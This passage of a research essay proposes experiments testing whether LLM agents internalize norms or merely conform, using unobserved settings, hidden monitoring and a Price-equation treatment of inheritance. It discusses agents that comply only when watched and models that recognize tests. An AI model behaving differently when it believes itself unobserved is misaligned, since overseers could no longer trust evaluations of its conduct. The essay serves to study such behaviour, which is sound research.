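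The agents' answers appeared in their next prompt, so what looks like a norm guiding behaviour may be an agent acting consistently with a number it had just read. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the answers are not direct evidence of what the models represent internally.

A further experiment suggests conformity rather than internalization. The researchers replaced four of the 12 agents with newcomers whose prompts set the acceptable contribution at half the group's level. When the replacement came at round 20, the newcomers almost completely adopted the group's norm and contributions within five rounds. Agents that had internalized the lower norm would have kept to it, at least for longer. The original members may also have been conforming to the higher norm without internalizing it, since they were never in the minority.

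None of these experiments shows internalization. Most of them measured cooperation while sanctions, reputation or other cooperators were present, and Pilgrim and colleagues' agents had no norm to internalize.

### A test for internalization

A direct test would start with a population that evolves under a punished norm, and a neutral population that has the same norm and the same rewriting but random survival. Researchers would then take agents from both and put them in new situations where nobody can observe, report or punish them and no later partner will learn what they did. The agents' responses would separate four motives:

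| Motive | Unobserved, others comply | Unobserved, others break the norm | Unobserved, no mention of the norm in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding sanctions | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Conformity | Complies | Breaks it | Complies if others do |
| Obeying the prompt | Complies | Complies | Breaks it |
| Internalized norm | Complies | Complies | Complies |

The last column poses a problem for experiments that evolve prompts. If the norm exists only in the prompt, deleting it from the prompt also deletes whatever the agent inherited. Counting the prompt as part of the agent would make it hard to tell an agent that values the norm from one that obeys any instruction. Training the model on its own experience and then testing it without the instruction would avoid the problem.

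The agent must also believe that it is unobserved. Current models sometimes recognize tests, so researchers would need to vary the cues that suggest a test and check whether compliance changes.

Compliance is weak evidence of internalization if the agent would gain nothing by breaking the norm, so the next step is to raise that gain until the agent breaks it. The gain must affect how many copies the agent leaves, and the agent must know about it. For example, an agent might comply when breaking the norm would gain it 0.3 units but break the norm when the gain is 0.5. If its limit is about 0.4 and the norm value v is 1, the basic norm-utility function gives a weight η of 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29.

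Finally, researchers would measure inheritance by testing each agent's copies in the same unobserved situations, away from their parent. Suppose parents that comply 90 per cent of the time have copies that comply 70 per cent of the time, and parents that comply 30 per cent of the time have copies that comply 40 per cent of the time. The parents differ by 60 points and their copies by 30, so half the difference is inherited.

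*Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) gives a version of the equation that suits this case:

change in mean compliance = Cov(w, z′) + E(Δz),

where z′ is the compliance of an agent's copies. The first term now combines selection with inheritance, and the second is the average change in copying, whatever the parents' fitness. If the four agents in the earlier example passed on only half their differences, selection would lower mean compliance by 0.0175 a generation instead of 0.035. With no inheritance it would have no effect, however strong it was.

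The same test could be applied to the theory of sanctions. One population would evolve under monitoring that agents can recognize, and another under hidden monitoring. If penalties favour internalization only when agents misjudge whether anyone is watching, unobserved compliance should rise above the neutral level only in the population with hidden monitoring.
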